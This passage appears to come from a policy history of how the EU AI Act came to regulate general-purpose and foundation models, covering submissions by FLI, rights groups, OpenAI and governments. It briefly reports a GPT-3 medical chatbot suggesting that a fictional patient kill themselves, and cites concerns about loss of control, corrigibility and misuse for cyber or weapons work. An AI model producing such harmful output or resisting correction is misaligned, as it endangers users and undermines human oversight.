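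| Researchers | No exemption for systems already in use | Exempt until design or purpose changes significantly | Not met |
| Commission officials | One set of rules for the single market | A regulation that applies directly in every member state | Met |
| Commission officials | Use existing product-safety procedures | Standards, conformity assessment, CE mark | Met |
| Commission officials | A voluntary quality label | Replaced by codes of conduct | Not met |

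Counting the demands that the proposal met would be misleading, since it favours groups that asked for little. Rights groups got none of their demands in full, but they had asked for several outright bans. Business associations had asked for something that suited a cautious official anyway. A match between a demand and the proposal doesn't prove influence either. For example, the proposal requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to state the computing resources used to develop, train and test it. This resembles what Belfield and colleagues had suggested, but officials may have taken the idea from them or thought of it themselves.

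As the table shows, fairness advocates largely determined the subject of the law, since the listed uses and the bias checks correspond to problems they had documented. They had much less success with remedies. Their letter gives AI lie detectors at European borders as an example of technology with no credible scientific basis, but the Commission listed lie detectors for police and border officials as high-risk. This meant a company could sell one if it documented the accuracy and signed the declaration, though data protection law would still apply.

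Industry got the procedure it preferred, but makers of hiring or credit software faced substantial costs and the risk of large fines, and the definition of AI was broad. Commission officials, who wrote the text, got more of what they wanted than anyone else. They kept a familiar legal framework and avoided both the wide bans that rights groups wanted and the milder option of a voluntary label.

### A text model in a hiring tool

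Suppose a company sells access to a model that can summarise and translate text and write computer code. A software firm builds the model into a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain buys the tool. Each organisation's duties depend on the intended purpose, which Article 3 defines by the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation.

- The model company has named no particular use, so its product is not on the list and none of the high-risk requirements apply. If the model chats with people, the company has to design it so that they know it is a machine.
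- The software firm sells a hiring tool under its own name, which makes it the provider of a high-risk system. It must comply with Articles 9 to 15, assess the tool, register it, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents.
- The supermarket is the "user", the proposal's word for an organisation that deploys a system. It must follow the instructions, monitor the tool, keep any logs it controls, make sure that the data it enters is relevant, and stop using the tool if it learns of a serious incident.

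The applicants have no role in this scheme. If the tool only reads their applications and never talks to them, the proposal does not require the supermarket to tell them about it, though data protection law may.

The software firm was in the most difficult position. Article 10 required it to show that the training data was representative and had been examined for bias, but the model company had collected that data. The Commission had clearly considered products built from bought-in parts, because the documentation had to describe how the firm used or modified other suppliers' pre-trained systems. But the high-risk rules did not oblige the model company to answer the firm's questions. A large customer might get the information through a contract. A small one could test the finished tool for bias, but would still have to sign a declaration about data it had never seen, and would risk the €30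 million fine.

If the model company had advertised its product as good for screening job applications, it would itself have become the provider of a high-risk system, so it had a strong reason to be vague about the product's uses.

There is another gap if the supermarket skips the hiring tool and pastes applications directly into the text model. Under Article 28, someone who changes the purpose of a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, but the text model was never high-risk. The supermarket might still count as the provider for putting a high-risk system into service under its own name, but it could reply that it had developed nothing and was using an ordinary product. If that reply held, nobody would be the provider, although the applicants would face the same danger.

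### Why the Commission could not add general models later

Under Article 7, the Commission could add new uses to Annex III without a new law, unless the Parliament or the Council objected within three months. An added system had to be intended for use in one of the eight areas and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the systems already listed.

Suppose officials had become worried about software that predicts which pupils will drop out of school. Education was one of the eight areas, so they could have added the software if the risk was serious enough. But if they had found that a general text model gave criminals useful help with cyberattacks, they could not have added the model, however great the danger, because it was not intended for any of the eight areas and its provider had not specified cyberattacks as a use. The Commission would have had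 to propose an amendment and get the Parliament and the Council to approve it.

The proposal's criteria for judging risk suited rare disasters better than the White Paper's phrase about risks that "can be expected to occur". Officials would consider how severe and probable the harm was, how many people it could affect and whether it was reversible. They would also consider whether the use had already caused harm or significant concern, according to reports or documented allegations. That criterion would count against a danger with no precedent, but it was one of several. The main obstacle was the limit to eight areas, which applied whatever the evidence.

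The testing rules had a similar limit. Makers of high-risk systems had to consider foreseeable misuse, but their testing did not need to go beyond what the intended purpose required. A firm selling a hiring tool would test how well the tool ranked applicants but would have no reason to check whether the underlying model could also write malicious software.

Two provisions went further. If an AI system complied with the law but still proved dangerous, national authorities could order the company to address the danger or withdraw the system. And if a product in a regulatory sandbox showed significant risks during development or testing, the company had to reduce them immediately or suspend the work. The second rule is close to what safety researchers would want for the most capable models, since it applied before sale. But it covered only products that companies chose to bring into a sandbox.

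These limits bear on how much early absence mattered. A general duty on powerful models would have been hard to draft in early 2021. But changing one sentence in Article 7 would have let the Commission add new areas as well as new uses, without requiring agreement on how dangerous future AI might be. That power would still have covered uses rather than models, so it might have helped only a little. None of the requests described in the 2020 submissions was for such a power.

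### How rights groups received it

Access Now (2021) responded in August. Its European policy manager, Fanny Hidvegi, had sat on the High-Level Expert Group. Before the proposal, Access Now had argued that the EU should regulate on the basis of rights, not risks, but it now described the text as a "workable framework" for protecting fundamental rights that needed "significant modifications". Its tone probably changed more because advocates could now only seek amendments to the Commission's draft than because it had changed its mind.

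Some of Access Now's objections were technical. The Commission had defined emotion recognition as software that infers feelings from biometric data, and biometric data as information that can identify a person. A system that guessed whether someone was nervous from their heart rate could therefore escape the rules, because heart rate does not necessarily identify anyone. Access Now proposed a wider definition of emotion recognition and then a ban on it. It also wanted to ban software that infers traits such as political views from people's bodies, arguing, "I can change my political views, but I cannot change my face."

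Access Now also asked for a list of criteria for unacceptable risk, so that lawmakers could add to the bans as evidence emerged. Under the proposal, the Commission could extend the high-risk list within its eight areas but could not extend the bans in Article 5. In discussing the disclosure rules, Access Now cited an experiment in which a medical chatbot based on GPT-3 suggested that a fictional patient should kill themselves, and argued that telling patients they are talking to a machine does not remove this danger. The example also fits the worry about general text models that the Oxford researchers had raised in a footnote a year earlier.

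On 30 November, a much larger group published a joint statement. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* lists 115 signatories, while EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) counts EDRi and 119 others. The list on EDRi's site includes organisations missing from AlgorithmWatch's, such as Human Rights Watch, so some probably signed late.

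The signatories asked for full bans on emotion recognition, crime prediction, the profiling of migrants and anyone's use of remote biometric identification in public places. They wanted deployers of high-risk systems to publish an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, and people affected by AI to have a right to an explanation and a judicial remedy. AlgorithmWatch's version calls the risk-based approach in its current form "dysfunctional", because the level of risk depends on where and how someone uses a system and nobody can fully determine it in advance, a sentence that does not appear in EDRi's summary. In both versions, the signatories ask for a way to update the area headings of Annex III as well as the uses under them, which would have removed the main obstacle in Article 7.

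The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences, signed the statement, though it had not signed the January letter. Its signature is evidence that people worried about catastrophic risk could support a rights campaign, as Bristow and colleagues would expect. But it was one signature among more than a hundred, so it is little evidence of who shaped the demands.

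None of the nine headings in the statement mentions general-purpose AI. The signatories mainly wanted more duties for organisations that deploy AI, because people encounter AI and suffer its consequences through those organisations. Belfield and colleagues had wanted more duties for suppliers of general components, because the fault might lie in what they supply. A law can contain both kinds of duty, and the hiring example suggests that it needs both. But a legislator who read only the November statement would have found very little about companies that supply models, because most of its changes were for deployers such as the supermarket.

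The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), dated the day before the statement, already contained a rewritten Article 6 and a revised list of high-risk uses.

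## 2021–2022: General-purpose AI enters the negotiations before ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, governments in the Council had been drafting text on general-purpose AI for a year. Researchers, campaigners and companies, including OpenAI, had commented on the drafts. Lawmakers therefore knew about the 2021 proposal's gap on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT drew public attention to it. But the Slovenian draft put no binding duty on developers of general-purpose systems, the French draft let them opt out, and the Czech draft left the Commission to set their duties later.

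### The submissions of August 2021

The Commission took comments on its proposal until 6 August 2021 and received 304, according to the legal news site JD Supra. At least two came from the catastrophic-risk community and discussed general systems.

In its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, dated 4 August 2021, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) expected later systems to be even more general than GPT-3. It wanted risk assessments to cover all of a system's intended uses and its foreseeable misuses, "instead of categorising AI systems by a limited set of stated intended purposes". The quoted wording appears in *Brakel2021FLIPosition*, a reader's published notes on the paper. According to another reader's notes, *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, FLI's evidence included GPT-3's tendency to link Muslims with shootings and bombs.

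FLI had identified the right problem, but nobody can list every use of a model that handles almost any text. FLI conceded in 2022 that providers could not foresee all misuses.

The other submission came from researchers in Cambridge and Valencia, including Haydn Belfield and José Hernández-Orallo, who had worked on the 2020 response to the White Paper. In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) named GPT-3 and DeepMind's MuZero as examples of increasingly general systems. They wrote that if a firm adapted a general language model for legal or medical decisions, it was unclear whether the firm or the model's developer had to meet the proposed requirements, which could create loopholes. They strongly recommended settling the question before such systems dominated the market, but did not propose an answer.

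Clarke and colleagues were more precise about Article 7, which let the Commission add new high-risk uses only within the eight listed areas. They asked the Commission to delete that condition and to give itself the power to add systems that could do substantial harm to society. Their example was a digital assistant that gives legal, financial or medical advice, which did not seem to fit any of the areas. They also wanted the article on robustness to mention "specification, assurance and alignment", terms from technical safety research. They welcomed the risk-based approach and suggested improvements, as the Cambridge submission of 2020 had done.

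The two submissions appeared within a week of each other, and both repeated a warning researchers had given in 2020. FLI was therefore early to raise the issue, but it was not the first or the only group to do so.

### Slovenia leaves the model company out

Slovenia held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2021, so its officials chaired the negotiations and wrote the compromise drafts. They asked governments for comments on the first 29 articles, and 18 member states replied. According to a progress report from 22 November, they added a section on general-purpose AI because someone might build a general system into another product, and the original provider might then have little or no influence over whether that product complied with the law. The officials concluded that whoever gave the system a purpose should count as its provider.

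The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the compromise text of 29 November, added a new Article 52a on general-purpose AI. Selling a general-purpose system would not alone bring it under the law, whether or not it was open source. Anyone who used the system for a regulated purpose, or built it into a regulated product, would become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

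In the hiring example, the company that makes the text model would have had no duties under Article 52a. The software firm that built the model into a ranking tool would still have been responsible for everything. The article did close one gap in the Commission's proposal, because a supermarket that pasted job applications directly into the text model would clearly have counted as a provider. But the supermarket would then have had to meet requirements on training data it had never seen, for a model it could not inspect.

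The preamble added that makers of general systems "should cooperate, as appropriate," with their customers and the authorities. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties, so a small firm whose questions went unanswered could not have relied on this sentence alone. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* describes the draft as excluding all general-purpose systems from the law's scope. That is accurate for the companies that made the systems, but not for customers who used them for a listed purpose.

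The draft also exempted research and development that did not lead to a system being sold or used. This matters for catastrophic risk because a laboratory could have trained and tested a dangerous model without any duties under the law. Rights groups did better on social scoring. The draft extended the ban to private companies, so it would have covered the landlord whom the Commission's version left out. But it also slightly widened the purposes for which police could use live face recognition.

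### What the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2022

FLI published its own draft articles in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) in March, and again with longer explanations in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) in May.

- **Article 3** defined a general-purpose system as one that can perform generally applicable functions, such as recognising images, answering questions or translating, and can have several intended and unintended purposes. FLI explained that a system that finds skin cancer in photographs has one purpose, and so does one that finds potholes, but a system that does both is more general.
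- **Article 4a** gave the maker six duties. It would have to meet the high-risk requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". It would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, give safety information to customers, check regularly for new risks and register the system in the EU database.
- **Article 4b** required a conformity assessment before sale, with a notified body involved.
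- **Article 4c** made a company that adapted a general system one of its providers, alongside the original developer.

FLI mainly argued that a single flaw in a general system could spread to hundreds of products. If the model had a bias against Muslims, the same bias could turn up in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots. It said the developer was best placed to find such a flaw, and that assessing the model once would cost less than having hundreds of customers assess it. FLI took part of this argument from ALLAI, a Dutch responsible-AI organisation, which had warned that small firms might find compliance technically impossible.

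The articles had weaknesses. A system that detected both skin cancer and potholes might have counted as general-purpose, so a small company could have needed an outside assessment for a fairly harmless product, even though most makers of hiring software could have assessed themselves. The phrase "to the fullest extent possible" would also have left companies considerable room to decide what was possible.

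Article 4c may also have undermined FLI's stated aim of making both the developer and the customer responsible. Its last sentence made the developer the provider "unless the Article 28 conditions apply", which could mean that the developer escaped its duties as soon as a customer adapted the system.

In its March paper, FLI also proposed loosening Article 7 so that a new high-risk use would have to meet only one of the two conditions. This would have let the Commission add uses outside the eight areas. Read literally, it would also have let the Commission add any use inside them, however harmless. Clarke and colleagues had suggested deleting the condition on areas, which would have kept the condition on how serious the risk was.

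FLI wrote about bias, small businesses and dependence on American suppliers, which officials already cared about. Neither paper mentions extinction or loss of control. FLI came closest to safety researchers' concerns when it discussed unexpected abilities. GPT-3 had unexpectedly become able to do arithmetic once it grew past a certain size, and FLI expected larger systems to acquire abilities that might be dangerous. It therefore wanted the planned European AI Board to monitor such systems and recommend changes. The May paper also charted how much computation had gone into training well-known systems, but did not suggest using these figures to decide which systems the law should cover.

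### How much of this was FLI's doing

In *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists its position papers and says it consulted the Center for Human-Compatible AI, among others. It does not claim credit for the articles on general-purpose AI, and the Council's documents contain no evidence that it deserves any. The November 2021 progress report attributes the Slovenian draft to discussions among governments and their written comments. The draft also freed developers from duties, which was the opposite of what FLI wanted.

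The list of functions in FLI's definition, from "image/speech recognition" to "question answering" and "translation", matches the list in the Slovenian preamble almost word for word. The Slovenian text came first, so FLI was borrowing from the Council on this point.

The French presidency, which followed Slovenia's, used the article numbers 4a to 4c for its own rules two months after FLI had used them. This is weak evidence that FLI influenced the French. The contents were quite different, and both may have been following the same discussions, since FLI reported in May that the French were considering moving the Slovenian article to 4a.

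FLI also acknowledged that other people had made similar proposals. It credited Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, whose draft opinion for the legal affairs committee suggested a version of FLI's idea of covering general systems by default. The public documents show FLI as one of several participants seeking similar changes, though it may have persuaded individual officials in meetings that left no public record.

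### France brings the companies in, with an exit

France circulated its text on general-purpose AI in May 2022. Government officials discussed it on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. A Council of the EU progress report lists nine earlier meetings on the law that year, so the discussion came late in the French presidency's work.

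The French presidency replaced the Slovenian article. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), from a digital policy think tank, explains that the new text covered general systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems" and gave their makers some of the duties of high-risk providers. The Council of the EU (2022) called these requirements "proportionate and tailored" and wanted companies to meet them before putting a system on the market. Makers would also have to cooperate with firms that built products on their systems. For the first time in the Council's drafts, the company behind the text model would have had obligations even though it had named no use for its product.

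The definition still gave the company some control over whether it was covered. FLI had focused on what a system could do, while the French preamble referred to systems "intended by the provider" to perform general functions in many contexts.

Article 4c contained a much larger exception, for companies that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions or accompanying information. The exclusion did not count if the company had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A text-model company could therefore avoid the duties by banning all high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, in its terms, as long as it had no good reason to expect customers to ignore the ban.

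OpenAI criticised this exemption in an undated white paper. The paper probably dates from the second half of 2022, since it cites a Czech draft from July and discusses GPT-3 but not ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that it already qualified for the exemption because it prohibited most high-risk uses. It worried that the clause on misuse might cancel the exemption and that all its general systems would be "captured by default", which was almost exactly what FLI had asked for.

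OpenAI's objection to the clause was reasonable, because a company that loses its exemption when it learns that customers may misuse its product has a reason not to find out. OpenAI proposed exempting companies that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps against it. This would have given companies a reason to check for misuse, but each company would have judged for itself whether its steps were reasonable, and would then have escaped the other duties. FLI's Article 4a dealt with the same problem by requiring every maker to assess misuse and offering no exemption.

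### The case for putting duties on customers

The white paper also contains the companies' main argument for regulating how a model is used instead of the model itself. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 is not high-risk "by itself", though people can use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI would not support a customer who wanted GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but might support one who used it to draft job advertisements that a person then checked. The two cases differ only in what the customer chooses to do, so it makes sense to give the customer the duties. Regulating the model according to its worst possible use would also burden the many customers with harmless uses.

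However, OpenAI described in the same paper how it supervised its customers. It sold access to GPT-3 over the internet, which allowed it to review sign-ups, monitor applications and stop repeated abuse. The Slovenian officials had excused model companies because these companies might have little influence over what happened to their systems later. That reasoning applies much better to a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download than to OpenAI. The argument about use also does not address flaws that begin in training, such as bias, because a customer who cannot see the training data can only test for their effects.

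OpenAI also objected to a provision in the draft report by the Parliament's lead committees, dated 20 April 2022, that would have classed some systems as high-risk if they generated text that falsely appeared to be written by a human. OpenAI feared that this would make GPT-3 high-risk whatever anyone used it for, and preferred a duty to disclose AI-generated content. Members of the Parliament were already considering stricter rules for text generators seven months before ChatGPT. OpenAI also complained that the proposal might require a new assessment each time a company substantially changed its system, which could delay safety improvements. It wanted an exception for changes that reduced risk, with a new assessment if they turned out to cause harm.

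Trade associations lobbied jointly. BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, a September 2022 response to the French text, was signed by software and business groups from countries including France, Lithuania and Greece. The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic also signed, while the Czech government was chairing the Council. That may have helped the associations get a hearing, but it is not evidence that Czech officials changed anything as a result.

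On the other side, FLI lists a civil society letter on general-purpose systems from October 2022. Researchers from the ethics community were also working on the subject. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said that the discussions behind a 2023 brief had begun before ChatGPT. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a brief on 24 November 2022, six days before ChatGPT's release. Mozilla argued that the Commission's draft did not account for general-purpose AI and that developers should share responsibility with the firms adapting their systems.

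These position papers are good evidence of what each side wanted, but not of how much money or staff it had. FLI's two papers from 2022 name different contacts, so it had at least two people working on the law. That was a small team compared with the combined membership of the trade associations, but more than the community had devoted to Brussels when the expert group was meeting.

### The Czech text postpones the duties

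The Council adopted its negotiating position, the general approach, on 6 December 2022 under the Czech presidency. ChatGPT had been released six days earlier, too late to have much effect on the text.

The Czech version kept the principle that general systems should meet high-risk requirements if customers might use them in high-risk ways. This was awkward because the requirements refer throughout to a system's intended purpose, which a general system lacks. The drafters therefore added a provision, quoted in ALLAI (2023), that any such reference should mean the system's possible high-risk uses. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compare the exercise to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

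Taken literally, the provision would have required a company selling a text model to consider how it might perform in every listed use, including ranking job applicants, marking exams and assessing asylum claims, even though the company sold none of these services. Each use needs different test data and a different measure of fairness.

The Council left the choice of requirements to the Commission, which would adopt an implementing act to fill in the details of the law without going through the full legislative procedure. According to JD Supra, the Commission would decide which requirements applied and in which situations after considering the characteristics of the systems, their effect on people's rights, technical feasibility and market developments. Under the general approach, the maker of a text model therefore knew that specific requirements would follow, but not what it would have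 to do to meet them.

There was a good case for waiting. Nobody had an agreed way to test a general-purpose model, and the Commission could have changed an implementing act more quickly than the Parliament and the Council could amend a law. The Commission would also have had more freedom than under its own 2021 proposal. But waiting would have moved the most important decisions to a stage where large companies could supply more technical advice than anyone else and the Commission could weaken requirements by arguing that they weren't feasible.

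Delegation would also have done little about catastrophic risk. The Commission could choose among the high-risk requirements and adapt them, but those requirements concerned listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A model that helped criminals carry out cyberattacks would have been covered because someone might also use it to rank job applicants, and the rules would not have directed its maker to test for cyberattacks. The FLI articles came closer to addressing such risks, because they required an assessment of foreseeable misuse even if the misuse was not on the list. The Council's general approach had no equivalent duty that applied to models because of what they could do.

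## 2023: ChatGPT and the agreement on general-purpose models

A year after the Council had left the Commission to set the duties of general-purpose AI makers, negotiators wrote them into the AI Act itself and added stricter ones for the most capable models. ChatGPT had become famous in the meantime. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and that its popularity surprised EU legislators and started a debate over whether general-purpose AI needed its own rules. Fairness advocates and the catastrophic-risk community both thought it did, and both wanted the rules to apply to the companies that develop the models.

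### The pause letter in Brussels

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop work for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. The Jerusalem Post reported FLI's warnings that AI could spread misinformation at an unprecedented rate and that machines might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace" humans. Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and researchers at DeepMind signed the letter. More than 26,000 people had signed by mid-April, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight*. The letter was much blunter than FLI's 2022 papers for EU lawmakers, which had not mentioned extinction or loss of control.

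Twelve members of the European Parliament replied in April, including the two rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, and members from three political groups besides their own. In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), they shared some of FLI's concerns but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", and they did not take up the proposed pause. They promised rules for foundation models within the AI Act. Foundation models, like the text model in the hiring example, are trained on very broad data so that other people can adapt them to many tasks. The members also asked Ursula von der Leyen and Joe Biden to convene a global summit, and urged laboratories to keep control over the AI they were building.

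The reply is good evidence that the people drafting the law had read FLI's letter and agreed that the subject needed political attention, but weaker evidence that the letter changed their plans. The members wrote that public access to powerful AI, and its improvement over the previous year, had prompted them to reconsider their work. A policy brief from a few days before the reply also cites reports that they were already weighing duties for developers. The letter probably added urgency and gave the rapporteurs an occasion to announce a position. It may also have helped them look moderate, because rules for foundation models seem mild beside a moratorium.

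### A brief that both communities signed

The policy brief came from the fairness side. Its lead authors included Timnit Gebru, who had co-authored *Gender Shades* and since founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute. Colleagues at Mozilla, Hugging Face and Yale worked on it with them.

Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023), in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, argued that some harms begin in development. General models had produced hate speech against minorities and had repeated phone numbers, addresses and medical documents from their training data. Like FLI in 2022, they thought the developer was best placed to deal with such faults. They warned that a law covering only finished products would let developers profit without being responsible.

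The same general-purpose model can write poems and rank job applicants. Gebru and her co-authors argued that because nobody can list and assess every use of such a model, assessment has to start with the model itself. They also criticized the Council's exemption for developers who excluded high-risk uses. They compared it to privacy notices, which had failed to protect people because people learn little from them about how companies use their data.

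They wanted a broad law and praised the Council's definition of general-purpose AI because it was not limited to chatbots. They wanted it to cover more ordinary software too, such as statistical models that someone could adapt to predict health risks or allocate welfare benefits. They were less precise about developers' duties. They thought developers should document their data and design choices as one step in a wider evaluation, but that legislators should not write particular tests into the law. Average accuracy can hide poor results for minorities, as *Gender Shades* had shown, and there were few agreed tests for language models. A fixed list of tests might therefore become a "superficial checkbox exercise". Kak went further in the Mozilla Foundation's announcement and said that the Act should treat general-purpose models as high-risk.

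The signatories included many people from the catastrophic-risk community. Six worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had raised the issue of general systems in its 2020 submission. Haydn Belfield and Jess Whittlestone, who had contributed to the Cambridge submissions, also signed, as did Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Olle Häggström, who had tried to help Metzinger save the long-term passage in 2019. Staff of Access Now and AlgorithmWatch signed too. Those from the catastrophic-risk community signed as individuals, and no safety group, including FLI, signed as an organisation. Mark Surman, the Mozilla Foundation's president, said in the announcement that people should concentrate on regulation "rather than being distracted by hype", which reads like a comment on FLI's letter from a few weeks earlier, though he did not name it.

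### Parliament's rules for foundation models

The Parliament's lead committees approved their text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions (Wodecki, 2023, *EU AI Act Passes Key Vote, Adds Rules for Foundation Models*). Members justified the new rules for foundation models by citing the models' "growing importance to many downstream applications and systems", according to Pinsent Masons' *MEPs' EU AI Act proposals focus on 'foundation models'*. The full Parliament adopted the text on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

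Its main provision on the subject was Article 28b. Before putting a foundation model on the market, the developer would have to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law
- examine the training data for bias and take measures against it
- reach appropriate levels of "performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity"
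- use less energy and record how much the model consumed
- write documentation that firms building on the model could use to comply with their own duties
- run a quality management system and register the model in the EU database

Developers of text and image generators also had to disclose that a machine had produced the content, build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data. The rules covered open-source models too, and companies could not avoid them by ruling out high-risk uses. In the hiring example, the text-model company would have had to look for bias in its data and give the software firm documentation.

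"Corrigibility" is a surprising word to find in an EU text. Safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off, a property central to worries about loss of control. Someone involved in the drafting evidently knew the safety literature, though the text doesn't show who. The European Parliament did not explain the word in the article, and a developer could have met the requirement with fairly ordinary tests. The provision for outside scrutiny was also weak. The article mentioned independent experts twice, both times after "such as", so they were only an example of an appropriate method.

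Article 28b made no distinction by size or ability. A university spin-off with a modest model and OpenAI with GPT-4 would have had the same duties, although the text required all providers to take the state of the art into account.

The same vote gave rights groups much of what they had demanded in their January 2021 letter. Members voted to ban live face recognition in public places, predictive policing, and emotion recognition by police, border guards, employers and schools. They also voted to require deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and to give people a right to complain and to ask for explanations. Fairness advocates therefore had more gains to defend in the final negotiations than the catastrophic-risk community did.

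### What FLI wanted from the final talks

FLI published its position on those negotiations in July. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, supported the duties in Article 28b but wanted a single category, so that the same duties would apply to every general-purpose system. They thought the Parliament's definition of foundation models could create a perverse incentive. A system sold only as a finished product might fall outside the definition, so a company could avoid the duties by keeping small European firms from building on its system. At the time, FLI classed Anthropic's Claude as a system sold only as a finished product.

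Brakel and Uuk also made three demands that went beyond the Parliament's text:

- **Outside assessment.** A notified body would examine the documentation and quality management of every general-purpose system before sale. Auditors would test for bias and unethical behaviour, and also for dangerous capabilities and possible use as a weapon.
- **Know-your-customer checks.** As banks do, developers would find out who was using the system and for what, check again regularly, and withdraw access if they found a risk.
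- **Release plans.** Developers would tell a new AI Office about systems still in development.

The last of these demands would have reached further back than product-safety law. The authors justified their demands partly with the arguments about bias and small businesses that FLI had used in 2022. They added that the same systems could help people without state backing develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons, and that models could cause accidental harm through "technical alignment failures". They asked lawmakers to look beyond ChatGPT to systems that act and plan.

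Part of the case rested on unpredictability, and FLI again pointed to GPT-3's unexpected ability to do arithmetic. The evidence for sudden new abilities was already disputed. *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI site that supports regulation, notes studies suggesting that some of these jumps may disappear under different metrics or better statistics. That weakens the claim that abilities arrive without warning, but a regulator would still want someone to test for them.

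The table compares what the two communities requested with the texts of 2023.

| Duty on the developer | Gebru and colleagues, April | Brakel and Uuk, July | Parliament, June | Final Act, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover models beyond chatbots | Yes, very broadly | Yes | Yes | Yes, if significantly general |
| No exit through a disclaimer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Act on bias in the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as a systemic risk; otherwise document the data |
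| Outside assessment before sale | Wide scrutiny, no fixed tests | Compulsory | Suggested | Not compulsory |
| Know-your-customer checks | Not raised | Yes | No | No |
| Address loss of control | Not raised | Alignment failures, dangerous capabilities | "Corrigibility" | Named in Recital 110 |

The two communities agreed on the first two rows because only the developer can see inside the model, and the developer is usually the richest company in the chain. They differed most over testing. Gebru and her co-authors feared that official tests would give companies an easy certificate, while FLI wanted companies to need a certificate before they could sell. Both had a point, since auditors in 2023 had few reliable tests, and a company without an auditor would choose its own tests.

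### France, Germany and Italy object

Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission seemed close to agreement on 24 October. They were discussing a tiered approach, with heavier duties for more powerful foundation models, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023). The talks broke down on 10 November, when the Parliament's team walked out of a technical meeting because Spain, which was chairing the Council, had no clear mandate to negotiate, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports. Large member states had turned against any binding rules for foundation models. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that when he left the room he would have given the law "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing.

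Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in a two-page paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They wrote that the Act regulates the application of AI "and not the technology as such", because the risks lie in how people use it. They opposed putting "un-tested norms" into law. Instead, developers would publish a model card, a short description of the model's abilities, limits, size and test results, and would follow a code of conduct based on principles that the G7 countries had agreed in the Hiroshima process. A European body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, and governments would consider them only if companies repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the breaches.

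Much of the press explained this as protection for two young companies. Germany's government strongly supported Aleph Alpha, a developer with funding from SAP and Bosch, and Cédric O, a co-founder of the French company Mistral and an ally of President Macron, handled Mistral's lobbying (Fortune, 2023). Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk* also attributes the change to pressure from national AI companies. This does not prove what moved ministers, but the timing and the companies' public complaints are consistent with that explanation.

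The three governments opposed tiers even though a tiered law would have spared smaller European developers. They argued that customers might trust a European model less if only the big American ones had to meet the rules, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, which cites a Reuters report. They therefore wanted the same light code for everybody.

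The paper also made the serious argument that nobody had tested rules for foundation models, which was much the same reason the Council had given for delay in 2022. But a model card is a developer's description of its own product. Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) pointed out that Google researchers had introduced model cards in 2019 and that companies already used them widely, so making them compulsory would change little. It also recalled that X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation. FLI disputed the claim that only uses are risky, replying that a model which gives instructions for making malware or pathogens is dangerous whoever builds an application on it.

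Businesses were divided. FLI could cite the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 enterprises and had complained that if the Act left out foundation models, the burden would fall on the firms that use them. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that leaving them out would be a historic failure. The Spanish presidency spent the weeks after the talks broke down looking for a compromise.

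### The rules agreed in December

The negotiators reached agreement late on 8 December after what Gstrein and colleagues call a 36-hour marathon. Disagreement over foundation models had nearly stopped the law, but the negotiators spent the last hours of the first long session on policing and on a national security exemption that France and others wanted, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. Rights groups lost ground on policing, as the final Act lets police use live face recognition in several situations, although the Parliament had voted for a ban.

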